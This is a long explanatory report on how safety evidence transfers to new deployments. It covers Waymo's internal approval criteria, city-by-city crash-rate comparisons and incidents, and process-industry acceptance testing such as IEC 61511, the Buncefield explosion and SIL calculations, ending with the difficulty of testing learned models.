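Before any regulator sees an application, the company has to convince itself. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out how Waymo does this. All of them work for Waymo. They list twelve criteria that the company applies before it approves a new version of its driving system:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
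| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How well it would avoid crashes that other road users start, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an alert, sober driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
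| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need rescue |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
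| Risk management | Known risks that remain open, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Problems in the working fleet, and whether to suspend some or all of the service |

Waymo applies these criteria to a particular "context", which consists of the vehicle and its configuration, the operational design domain, the target locations and the size of the deployment, measured by the maximum number of miles the fleet may drive. A new city therefore changes the context even if the software stays the same. Some of the work is local, because engineers have to identify the traffic rules that apply, turn them into testable requirements, and adjust the human crash rate to make the comparison fair.

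Some evidence from earlier driving can support a launch in a new place. Waymo combines tests of the new version of its driving system with driving records from earlier versions that it considers still relevant. This is reasonable, because ignoring millions of earlier miles would discard most of what the company knows. But it lets the company that wants to expand decide which earlier miles apply to the new place, which is the hardest judgement.

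When Waymo's safety board approves a new version, it also decides which conditions to allow, how gradually to release the version, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles between cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where the approved domain covers the same range of rainfall, but one gets more rain than the other. The risk and the company's uncertainty about it then differ between the two cities.

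Limiting mileage is a sensible response to that uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects one serious crash per 10 million miles in a new city but thinks the true rate could be four times as high. If it caps the first release at 500,000 miles, it should expect 0.05 serious crashes, or 0.2 at the higher rate. It can raise the cap as it learns more. A hospital limits its risk in the same way when it switches on an alarm in a few wards first.

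The paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should agree on which measures to use before they agree on minimum scores. Waymo sets internal targets before each evaluation, but it combines the twelve results by judgement rather than a formula, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a version passed comfortably or barely. The paper does say that single events have blocked a deployment or restricted an active one, which is some evidence that the process constrains what Waymo deploys. A separate team writes the safety case and challenges the methods, but it also works for Waymo.

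Waymo told the utilities commission that it had found its technology "highly transferable to new environments", but that it also completes a thorough validation before driving without a human in any new area. Waymo has more reason than anyone to believe that its evidence carries over, and a strong commercial interest in moving fast, so the fact that it still retests locally is a good argument for local testing. But Waymo's statement gives a city no way to check how well the testing went.

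### Could one safety case cover the whole country?

Congress may take much of this decision away from the states. According to the law firm Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would bar states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system into interstate commerce if its manufacturer has developed a safety case. The bill was still before Congress in May 2026, and the firm called its prospects uncertain.

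In California, a company's safety case has to satisfy the DMV. If the federal test were only that a company had "developed" a safety case, a state could lose the power to reject a bad one, unless a federal regulator took over reviewing it.

Even without a new law, the boundary between federal and state power is unclear. The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and make traffic rules. A robotaxi's software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving, so both levels of government have a plausible claim to regulate it. Covington suggests that some of California's requirements, such as a light showing that the system is engaged, may already intrude on NHTSA's authority. The firm also expects other challenges to the 2026 rules, including a legal action threatened by the Teamsters union.

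A national rule appeals to companies because they could stop repeating the same safety demonstrations in each new place. SVLG called it arbitrary to demand new test miles when a company adds a few local roads or changes its hours. Covington notes that companies may have to allow for regulatory delays whenever they plan a change. Companies could also point out that a person with an Arizona driving licence doesn't have to take another test to drive in California. The comparison is fair up to a point, but if a robotaxi's software misreads a Californian road sign, a whole fleet rather than one driver may repeat the mistake at every such sign until somebody notices.

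Companies sometimes want more regulation, though. After Tesla's cars appeared in New York, a Waymo spokesperson said that the arrival of more operators showed "the need for a rigorous framework". A company that has already done the testing has an interest in making its competitors do it too.

San Francisco bases its case for local oversight on what its own staff have seen. In a letter, the transportation agency reported that firefighters at an overturned car found five or six driverless cars stopped nearby and couldn't quickly tell whether they would stay still. Police escorting dignitaries had to park a motorcycle in front of each driverless car along the route because the cars didn't reliably respond to officers' signals. Dispatchers and emergency crews had waited as long as 90 minutes for a company to send somebody to a stuck vehicle. The city pays for this extra work, while the DMV collects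 the permit fees. The agency has an interest in making the problems sound serious, and its letter doesn't establish how common they are. But a company's national crash figures would probably miss most of them, since a driverless car can delay a fire engine by several minutes without a crash.

The agency's requests were fairly modest. It wanted monthly figures on how quickly companies answer calls from emergency crews, and it suggested that the DMV could make a company with a poor record improve before adding cars or moving into new territory. Permission to expand would then depend on evidence from the places a company already serves, but no city would get a veto. The SELF DRIVE Act might still let a state collect those figures, but the state could lose the power to delay an expansion because of them.

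## Does a robotaxi's safety record in one city hold in the next?

Regulators could decide on expansions more easily if a company's record in its current cities predicted its record in the next one. Only Waymo publishes enough data to check. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were in about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

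| | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles (millions) | 92.1 | 82.4 | 67.1 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.95 | 6.71 | 2.49 | 3.25 | 6.44 |
| Difference | −71% | −90% | −65% | −84% | −87% |

So far, Waymo's crash rate has carried over fairly well from city to city. The rate in its worst city is less than twice the rate in its best, while the human rate varies more than threefold. Even the differences in Waymo's rate may be due to chance. A standard statistical test gives about an 18% chance of differences at least this large if the true rate were the same in all five cities.

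Percentage reductions in crashes carry over less well, because they depend on how dangerous the local human drivers are. If Waymo's cars crashed in Phoenix at the rate they do in San Francisco, the reduction in Phoenix would be 66%, not 90%. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the crashes avoided, and without it the overall reduction falls from 82% to 73%. A city that expects the advertised 82% reduction may get a smaller one even if the cars drive as well there as they do elsewhere.

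Five cities are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Waymo chose them, and none gets much snow. Atlanta's figure is based on about seven crashes, so the true rate there could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 crashes per million miles. Waymo served 13 areas by November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*), so most have no published comparison yet. The record combines every software version Waymo has used without a driver, but the next city will get the newest one.

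### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. It divides the number of crashed vehicles, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles that people drove there. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars per mile with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

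Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, and correcting for this raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by about 47%. Waymo applies the same national estimate everywhere, although it acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

The last adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do 80% of their driving in a city's suburbs, where they have 2 crashes per million miles, and 20% downtown, where they have 7. They average 3 crashes per million miles across the city. If a robotaxi company does 60% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of streets would average 5. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would seem no safer than the city's human drivers, though it crashes 40% less often than people would on the streets it drives.

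Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, describe how Waymo makes this adjustment. They divide each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculate:

human baseline = Σ (Waymo's miles in a cell × human crash rate in that cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

This is the same kind of reweighting a hospital can do by age. In 2024 it raised the injury baseline by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. Its effect can also change within a city. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less than in the rest of the city, so the reweighting lowered the baseline at first. It began to raise the baseline as the service spread to the busier northeast. A good record from a company's first neighbourhood is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the same city.

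Time of day also affects crash rates. *Do time of day and day of week matter* compared Waymo with people driving in the same counties at the same hours. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, human crash rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the average. Matching both place and time raised the human baseline by 41% to 71%, depending on crash severity. Waymo's cars still had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles.

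According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), 53% of the injury crashes avoided in the study would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Human drivers do badly at night partly because some of them are drunk or exhausted. Being safer than they are is a real benefit if a robotaxi replaces a drunk driver, but it is an easier standard than being safer than a sober taxi driver on the same street. Waymo says no public taxi or ride-hailing data would allow a comparison with taxi drivers across a wide range of crashes.

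### An outside check

Waymo employees wrote the Chen paper and produce the company's regular crash comparison. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* covers 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the federal reports on each crash and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would probably, or at least possibly, have reported to the police. By this method, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

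The second figure almost matches Waymo's 82%, but the two studies disagree widely about individual cities:

| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's baseline | 1.95 | 6.71 | 2.49 | 3.25 |
| IIHS's baseline | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 1.42 |

In Waymo's baseline, people driving in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as people driving in Phoenix, but in IIHS's baseline they have slightly fewer. Waymo adjusted for unreported crashes and for where its cars drive, and IIHS did not. Removing both adjustments, at their 2024 sizes, would lower Waymo's San Francisco figure from 6.71 to about 3.3. Much of the remaining gap between that figure and IIHS's probably exists because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs where Waymo did little or no driving at the time.

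Waymo's baseline is therefore the better match for its San Francisco service, but it depends on more assumptions, and the choice of baseline changes which city looks best. Waymo's injury reduction is larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix by its own figures, but smaller by IIHS's (76% in San Francisco and 81% in Phoenix). IIHS's analysis included only 14 Waymo injury crashes, too few to establish which city had the larger reduction. Its result for Austin, where Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% above the human rate, is based on two Waymo crashes. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo launches later, or to other companies.

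The independent study also depends on Waymo for some of its data. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate any other robotaxi company's crash rate in any city.

The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the descriptions from all the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the companies' wording. Anyone who relies on the descriptions could make the same mistake.

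Injury figures also depend on how often the cars are empty. In IIHS's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that, across all operators, empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure somebody. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This is persuasive evidence of an overall reduction in crashes, but a city where the cars carry passengers more of the time would probably have somewhat more injuries for the same number of crashes.

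Local drivers also affect a robotaxi's crash rate. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. In the IIHS study, the other vehicle hit the Waymo in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle crashes of this kind. Waymo's software can't do much about a driver behind the car who is looking at a phone, so Waymo's crash rate could rise in a city with more such drivers even if its cars drove the same way.

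### Which outcomes are still too rare?

Deaths are too rare for a comparison with human drivers, even when all the cities are combined. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would include about one fatal crash, so the lack of one in Waymo's record for those years is little evidence of a lower rate. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to report a separate comparison for deaths. If it had, the local baseline would matter a great deal, since people driving on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as people in Boston.

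Serious injuries are frequent enough to compare Waymo with human drivers overall, but not in every city. Waymo's figures imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death across the five cities, compared with about 58 at the human rate. Atlanta had none, which Waymo reports as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so zero could easily be luck. A newly served city won't have a useful figure of its own for years, and until then people assessing safety there will have to rely on less serious crashes and on results from elsewhere.

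### School buses and floods

Some of Waymo's best-known failures barely affect its crash rate. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses stopped for children. Some violations came after Waymo updated its software to prevent them.

Testing in almost any American city could have exposed the fault, provided it took place during term and at the hours when school buses run. Drivers across the United States have to stop for these buses when they are loading, and federal regulators were already investigating a similar case in Atlanta. Austin provided an independent observer, the school district, which had cameras on its buses and a strong reason to look at the footage.

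Waymo cars have also driven onto flooded roads. Any city can flood, but where water collects and how fast it rises differ from one city to the next. Driving in rain is a different skill from judging whether the water ahead is five centimetres deep or fifty. The crash data are little help in assessing either skill, since only 2 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads and nobody has published how many miles the cars drove on wet roads.

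A test before launch would have found the problem only if a flood had occurred during it. Engineers could learn more by building a flooded road on a test track, which can be anywhere, and by asking local officials which underpasses and low crossings flood. Asking officials is a local check, but it requires a map and a few conversations rather than thousands of miles of test driving.

### The San Francisco power cut

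In December 2025, a power cut left traffic signals dark across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for an answer.

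A small test fleet would probably have passed through the same junctions without trouble, because staff could have answered a few requests quickly. The failure depended on the fleet's size and how many cars needed help at once. Waymo could have tested for this failure anywhere by simulating a city-wide outage and counting the unanswered requests. The local facts it would have needed were the numbers of cars in the city and staff on shift.

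In a letter to California's utilities commission the following month, Waymo said a dedicated team uses exercises and real events to assess the company's readiness for disruptions, and that it was exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers. A city could reasonably ask to take part in one of these exercises before a launch, and again when the fleet doubles.

### Fire crews

San Francisco's firefighters have had trouble with driverless cars, and firefighters in any city could have the same trouble, because fires and road accidents happen everywhere. But fire departments differ in how they close a street and whom they call when a car is in the way, and a company can practise those procedures with the local department.

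Ordinary road tests may miss this kind of failure. Waymo says that its trained drivers, who sit at the wheel during some tests, are more likely to take over in atypical traffic. They should do so at the scene of a fire, but the company then doesn't see what the car would have done alone. Engineers can simulate the rest of the encounter, but a simulated firefighter will behave only as they expect.

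### The freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

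The incidents took place on Bay Area freeways, in Waymo's home region. The DMV's order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company must have thought similar incidents could happen elsewhere. This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led Waymo to stop freeway rides in California.

A test before launch, whether on Highway 101 or in Phoenix, could have found the fault if it had included enough nighttime closures with cones and police in unusual positions. Waymo needed more evidence about construction zones, regardless of where it came from.

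The crash figures did not indicate this problem beforehand, because Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. A regulator who relied on the 82% figure to approve freeway service would have been applying a result from one kind of road to another.

### Should each city run its own test?

These failures weaken the case for requiring a fixed number of test miles in every new city. Three of the five occurred in or around San Francisco, where Waymo had years of experience, so a test for newcomers would have come too early to catch them or missed them. And at Waymo's average rate, a company should expect only 0.02 injury crashes over California's 25,000 further miles.

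Testing for particular conditions looks more useful. In 2023, Waymo described how it takes a small fleet to a new city, where specialists drive the cars by hand and then supervise while the software drives. Engineers also test the software in a virtual copy of the city. The company said that testing in Miami's rain had been key to carrying passengers in the rain in California and Phoenix. If so, a regulator in Phoenix should want to see the Miami results, and repeating the whole test during a dry week in Phoenix would add little.

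Local checks are still worthwhile where local conditions differ or outsiders can observe the cars. A school district can report what its buses record, and a fire department can rehearse with the company. These checks should continue after launch, because a fleet of 1,000 cars may cause trouble during a blackout or fire even if a fleet of 20 did not.

Cities also need to know about robotaxi problems in other cities. If a car drives into a construction zone in San Francisco, that is a good reason to check the same software in Texas, even though a clean record in San Francisco wouldn't prove that the cars can cope with a flooded crossing in Texas. Waymo applied this reasoning itself in November when it stopped freeway rides nationwide. A state with no safety case to review and no mileage reports would have had little basis for ordering the same pause.

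## What does a site acceptance test check that a factory test cannot?

A robotaxi company largely decides for itself how to test its cars in a new city. In the process industry, which includes chemical plants, refineries and waterworks, the buyer and the vendor of a control system agree on the tests beforehand. Mistakes are cheap to fix at the vendor's factory, but the system is connected to real pipes, valves and power supplies only at the plant.

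Suppose a chemical plant orders a system that shuts down a reactor before the pressure can burst it. Three sensors measure the pressure. A small computer, called a *logic solver*, closes a valve on the feed pipe if at least two sensors read more than 12 bar. The sensors, logic solver and valve together perform one *safety function*. A separate control system handles the reactor's everyday operation.

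IEC 62381 covers acceptance tests for automation systems. A 2023 draft of the current edition made three tests compulsory for every new system: the factory acceptance test, the site acceptance test and a *site integration test*, which checks that connected systems work together. The edition published in 2024 also added an optional integration test at the factory. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, engineers can use IEC 62381 for basic checks of a safety system, but it doesn't cover validation. Validation falls under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety shutdown systems.

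### From specification to start-up

The details vary by contract, but the reactor's shutdown system would typically go through these stages:

| Stage | Who runs it and who watches | What they record | What should block the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The plant's owner writes it and an independent engineer reviews it | What each safety function must do, how fast and how reliably | A missing limit or response time |
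| Factory acceptance test | The vendor runs it and the buyer watches | Program version, results and open problems | A failed test that nobody has repeated |
| Shipping and installation | A contractor installs the system and the owner's engineers inspect it | Inspections, calibrations and changes to the drawings | Damage, wrong parts or an unexplained departure from the design |
| Site acceptance test | The vendor or contractor runs it and the owner watches | Results, open problems and a certificate | An installation that doesn't match the specification |
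| Site integration test | The suppliers of the connected systems run it and the owner watches | Results for each connection | A signal that doesn't arrive or has the wrong effect |
| Safety validation | The owner's team runs it and an independent assessor watches a sample | Results for each safety function, with the versions tested | A safety function that hasn't passed |
| Handover | The owner decides, with the assessor's report | Manuals, training and remaining problems | A serious open problem or a bypass still in place |

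The specification has to define how quickly the system must act. If the pressure can rise from 12 bar to bursting point in 20 seconds, the valve must close sooner than that. *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences* (Keswick, 2019) describes projects that never fully defined this time and assumed the system would be fast enough. At such a plant, a tester who timed the valve at 25 seconds could not know that it had failed.

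Ed Marszal, the president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, compares the factory test to test-driving a car before paying for it. The factory test usually covers only the logic solver, with its cabinet, wiring and program, because the sensors and valves are standard products that come from elsewhere. Testers send the logic solver electrical signals that imitate the sensors and check its outputs. They also cut and restore the power to make sure the system doesn't suddenly open valves when it restarts. Marszal warns that motor starters and the operators' screens may be missing from the test. For equipment that will sit on the seabed, it can be worth bringing the sensors and valves to the factory, because mistakes are hard to fix later.

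The testers must record which version of the program they tested, because otherwise the plant can't tell whether it received the version that passed. Keswick has found projects that did not identify the version tested, tests with no criteria for passing, and failed tests that nobody repeated.

Both sides keep a *punch list* that records every problem, the correction needed, who is responsible and when they finished it. The 2023 draft lets a system go into operation with open items if the parties have documented and agreed on them. This is practical, since a misspelt label can wait, but a system with a signed certificate may still have unresolved problems.

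After installation, engineers look for damage, loose wires and parts of the wrong type, such as a 24-volt module where the design calls for 120 volts. Once the site acceptance test is complete, they check each circuit between the cabinet and the equipment in the plant. The integration test then covers faults that no single supplier would notice. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report on a 2005 explosion at an oil depot north of London, describes a red emergency stop button on the control room's screen that was supposed to close the valves on the fuel tanks but had never been connected. Several supervisors didn't know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tested the button. Pressing it at the depot would have revealed the fault, which a factory test of the screen could have missed.

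Safety validation tests the whole function. Goteti's *How and When Do I Validate, Proof Test and Re-Validate My SIS* recommends simulating high pressure at the sensing device itself, if possible, instead of sending a false electrical signal from the transmitter. ("SIS" stands for safety instrumented system, the industry's term for a shutdown system.) The electrical signal would close the valve even if dirt had blocked the tube between the reactor and the sensor. The team also checks what happens when a sensor fails or the plant loses power or compressed air. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats any utility that the safety function needs as part of the safety system.

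IEC 61511 lets the plant count the factory results towards validation of the logic solver, so the site tests can focus on what has changed since. This is a good model for dividing evidence between a vendor and a deployer, but it works only if the program and settings are the same as they were at the factory.

IEC 61511 requires an assessment before start-up, led by a senior expert who did not work on the stages under review. Keswick recommends separating problems that should stop the start-up from those that merely need improvement. The owner still makes the final decision, though, and loses money every day the plant is idle. British inspectors can later ask for the evidence. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* lists factory test, commissioning and validation reports among the records that a high-hazard site might supply.

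Marszal uses "site acceptance test" to mean safety validation, while IEC 62381 uses it for a narrower check that the installation follows the specifications and instructions. A contract that specifies only a "site acceptance test" might therefore leave out the pressure test on the reactor.

### Why isn't a certified part enough?

Safety functions have a *safety integrity level*, or SIL, from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most reliable. Vendors can have a part independently certified as suitable for functions up to a certain level. Keswick writes that in the early years of these standards, companies put too much emphasis on buying "SIL certified" equipment, as if that guaranteed a safe system.

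The certificate covers the part as its maker supplied it, before anyone programs it for the plant. Goteti, who works for the control-system manufacturer Honeywell, points out that a badly written program can introduce new faults into a logic solver certified to SIL 3. If the reactor's programmer required all three sensors to agree instead of two, one broken sensor could disable the shutdown, even though the certificate would still be accurate.

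Installation and maintenance can also disable a working part. At Buncefield, a tank had a switch that was supposed to stop the flow of petrol if the level got too high. The switch had a test lever, which needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the installers seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After a routine test, the lever could then stay or fall into a position that disabled the switch.

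On the night of the explosion, the tank's ordinary level gauge stuck and the switch did not respond. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion injured over 40 people. The switch could have passed a site test that only checked whether it reacted to a high level, and still have been left unable to react afterwards. The test also needed to cover returning the switch to service, with instructions that the depot's own staff could follow.

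HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* advised companies with the same type of switch to check theirs immediately. The weakness was in the switch's design and instructions, so other sites could have the same problem even if their switches had not yet failed.

### Why does the test interval matter?

A shutdown valve may sit open for years before anyone needs it to close. If it sticks, nobody may notice until the next test or the next emergency. Engineers estimate the average probability that a safety function will fail when needed with this formula:

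average probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of dangerous undetected failures × time between tests ÷ 2

The division by two is there because a fault could begin at any time between two tests. On average it begins halfway through, so it lasts for half the interval. Suppose the reactor's whole safety function has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours:

| | Test every year | Test every five years |
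|---|---|---|
| Hours between tests | 8,760 | 43,800 |
| Average probability of failure on demand | 0.0044 | 0.022 |
| Expected failures | 1 in 228 demands | 1 in 46 demands |
| Safety integrity level | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |

SIL 2 requires a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, and SIL 1 between 0.01 and 0.1. The equipment is identical in both columns, but the plant loses a safety level by testing it less often. A vendor can supply the failure rate, but the safety claim also depends on a maintenance schedule that the vendor doesn't control.

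The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. Suppose the yearly test checks that the valve moves but not that it seals, and so misses a fifth of the faults. If those faults stay hidden until a ten-yearly overhaul, the average probability rises to 0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044, or about 0.012, and the function drops to SIL 1.

The probabilities of failure for the sensors, logic solver and valve add up, so the total depends mostly on the least reliable part. Goteti gives an example of a logic solver that detects 99% of its own dangerous faults and needs a full test only every ten years. Its probability of failure is about 0.00005. (The printed answer is twice that, because it omits the division by two.) If the rest of the reactor's safety function has a probability of failure of 0.0044, buying a better logic solver would barely reduce the total.

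No acceptance test can confirm a rate of one failure per million hours, or about one every 114 years, so the plant has to rely on evidence from other equipment at other sites. The hospital in earlier sections, by contrast, can measure its alarm's sensitivity on its own patients within months.

Keswick also warns that engineers find these calculations so attractive that they neglect duller problems such as training and procedures. The formula covers random failures, such as a part wearing out. Goteti notes that no mathematical method currently exists to quantify the rate of failures caused by design mistakes. The same is true of failures involving a padlock that nobody knew was important.

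### When is past experience enough?

A plant can sometimes justify using a device by its operating record instead of a certificate. The contents list of the current edition of IEC 61511 shows separate requirements for this *prior use* evidence (IEC (2017)). Broadly, the plant needs to identify the exact device, show that it has worked well for long enough in similar conditions, and check that the manufacturer controls changes to it. The conditions matter because a valve that has lasted ten years in clean water may fail within a year in a sticky polymer.

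To be 95% confident that a device has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company needs about 3 million operating hours without such a failure. It could get them by running 100 valves for a little under three and a half years. Those hours count only if somebody would have noticed and recorded a failure.

Buncefield shows how such records can mislead. The tank's gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the explosion on December 11. Supervisors often freed it by raising it and letting it settle again, and they did not enter the failures in the electronic defect log. The operations manager did not know how often it failed. Anyone who had used that log as prior-use evidence would have concluded that the gauge was reliable. A robotaxi company that counts only the crashes it reports would similarly leave out near misses.

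### Which changes reopen the tests?

A plant keeps its tests up to date through *management of change*, a formal procedure for deciding who may approve a modification and what they must check first. As Goteti describes it, the plant records the reason for the change, works out which safety functions it could affect and decides which earlier stage to return to. If a new hazard prompted the change, engineers return to the hazard study. They revalidate the system before restarting it and then update the documents.

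Several kinds of change call for revalidation:

- adding, altering or removing a safety function, often after a hazard review, which American plants usually carry out every five years
- changing a function because it causes too many false shutdowns
- replacing a logic solver or other component that fails too often
- changing the program or the logic solver's built-in software.

Depending on the required safety level, the team may retest only the affected functions or all of them. For new built-in software, Goteti recommends a complete functional test of every safety function. This recommendation is much stricter than how California treats new robotaxi software.

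Keswick advises against putting safety functions and ordinary ones in the same program, because a minor change to an ordinary function then requires the same costly revalidation as a change to the shutdown function. Separating them lets staff improve the everyday controls without repeating the safety tests each time.

A new use can also invalidate old tests, even if the equipment is unchanged. The amount of fuel passing through the Buncefield depot had quadrupled since the late 1960s, partly because it took over the work of a neighbouring terminal that closed in 2002. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. If a tank had room for another 300 cubic metres, that increase would cut the time until it was full from 33 minutes to 20. This is the industrial equivalent of distribution shift, and a change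 procedure that covers only new parts would miss it.

### Robot cells

Factory robots need an assessment of the installed application for similar reasons. A robot arm's manufacturer doesn't know what tool the arm will hold, how heavy the load will be or where people will stand. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper is dangerous with a blade. ISO 10218-2, the international standard for robot applications, therefore requires the *integrator*, the company that assembles the robot, tools and guards into a working cell, to assess the risks of the whole cell. If the factory deploying the robot acts as its own integrator, it has to do this assessment itself.

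Suppose a light beam stops the robot when somebody walks through it. A common calculation uses an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to stop, the beam needs to be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus an allowance for reaching through it. With a heavier tool, the robot might take 0.8 seconds to stop, and the distance would grow to 1.28 metres plus the allowance. The integrator has to measure the stopping time with the real load, and measure it again if the factory changes the tool.

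### What do these tests miss?

The best-known evidence on why control systems fail comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003). It analyses 34 incidents, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports how often each stage was the primary cause. The percentages imply these numbers of incidents:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
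| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Factory and site tests are good at finding mistakes in design, implementation and installation, which caused 7 of the 34 incidents. Another 12 were due to changes, operation or maintenance, mostly after the acceptance tests would have finished. The largest group, 15, came from the specification, which testers take as given.

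The study is weak evidence of how much acceptance testing achieves. It covers incidents that happened despite whatever tests the plants had done, so installation errors may be rare in it because site tests usually catch them. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* also warns that the 6% figure may be misleading, because poor installation can cause major problems. The sample is small and old; HSE first published the analysis in 1995 and left it unchanged in the 2003 edition, saying the lessons still applied.

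A test against a specification can miss a fault in the specification itself, as an example in *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, shows. A site used its water supply for firefighting and had an alarm that sounded if the pressure dropped, so that staff could switch to another source. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up and the alarm didn't sound. The designers had wanted to know whether water was available, but they had specified an alarm that detected low pressure.

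This alarm could have passed a factory test, a site acceptance test and even the safety validation in IEC 61511. Despite its name, that validation is mainly verification, because it also compares the installed system with a written specification. To find the fault, somebody would have had to close the supply valve at the site and see whether the alarm sounded. Plants should therefore include operators in site tests and let them act out the emergencies they worry about, as well as the cases on the list.

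### What if the system is a learned model?

The reactor's shutdown logic is simple enough to test completely. If each of the three sensors can read normal, read high or fail, there are 27 combinations, and the specification can list the right response to each. If a robot cell uses a camera and a learned model to detect people, engineers can specify that the robot must stop when a person enters, but they cannot list every image the camera might produce, with every combination of clothing, posture, light and steam. A model that passes a test on 1,000 images can still fail on the next one, and its program contains no rule an engineer could inspect to find out why.

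The acceptance test then has to be statistical, as it is for a hospital alarm. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1 person in 100, the factory needs about 300 trials without a miss, or about 3,000 for fewer than 1 in 1,000. The trials also have to represent the people and conditions in that factory, so tests in the vendor's well-lit laboratory can't replace them. The factory could collect some of the evidence by running the model without letting it control the robot, as hospitals do in a silent trial.

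The punch list also works less well for an AI model than for wiring. A technician can tighten a loose wire and repeat the test. But if the model fails to detect people in dim light, the vendor may retrain it on darker images, which can also change its behaviour in bright light. Since no part of the model is clearly unaffected, the factory can't leave any part out of the retest. Under ordinary management of change, each retrained version would need the full set of trials again.

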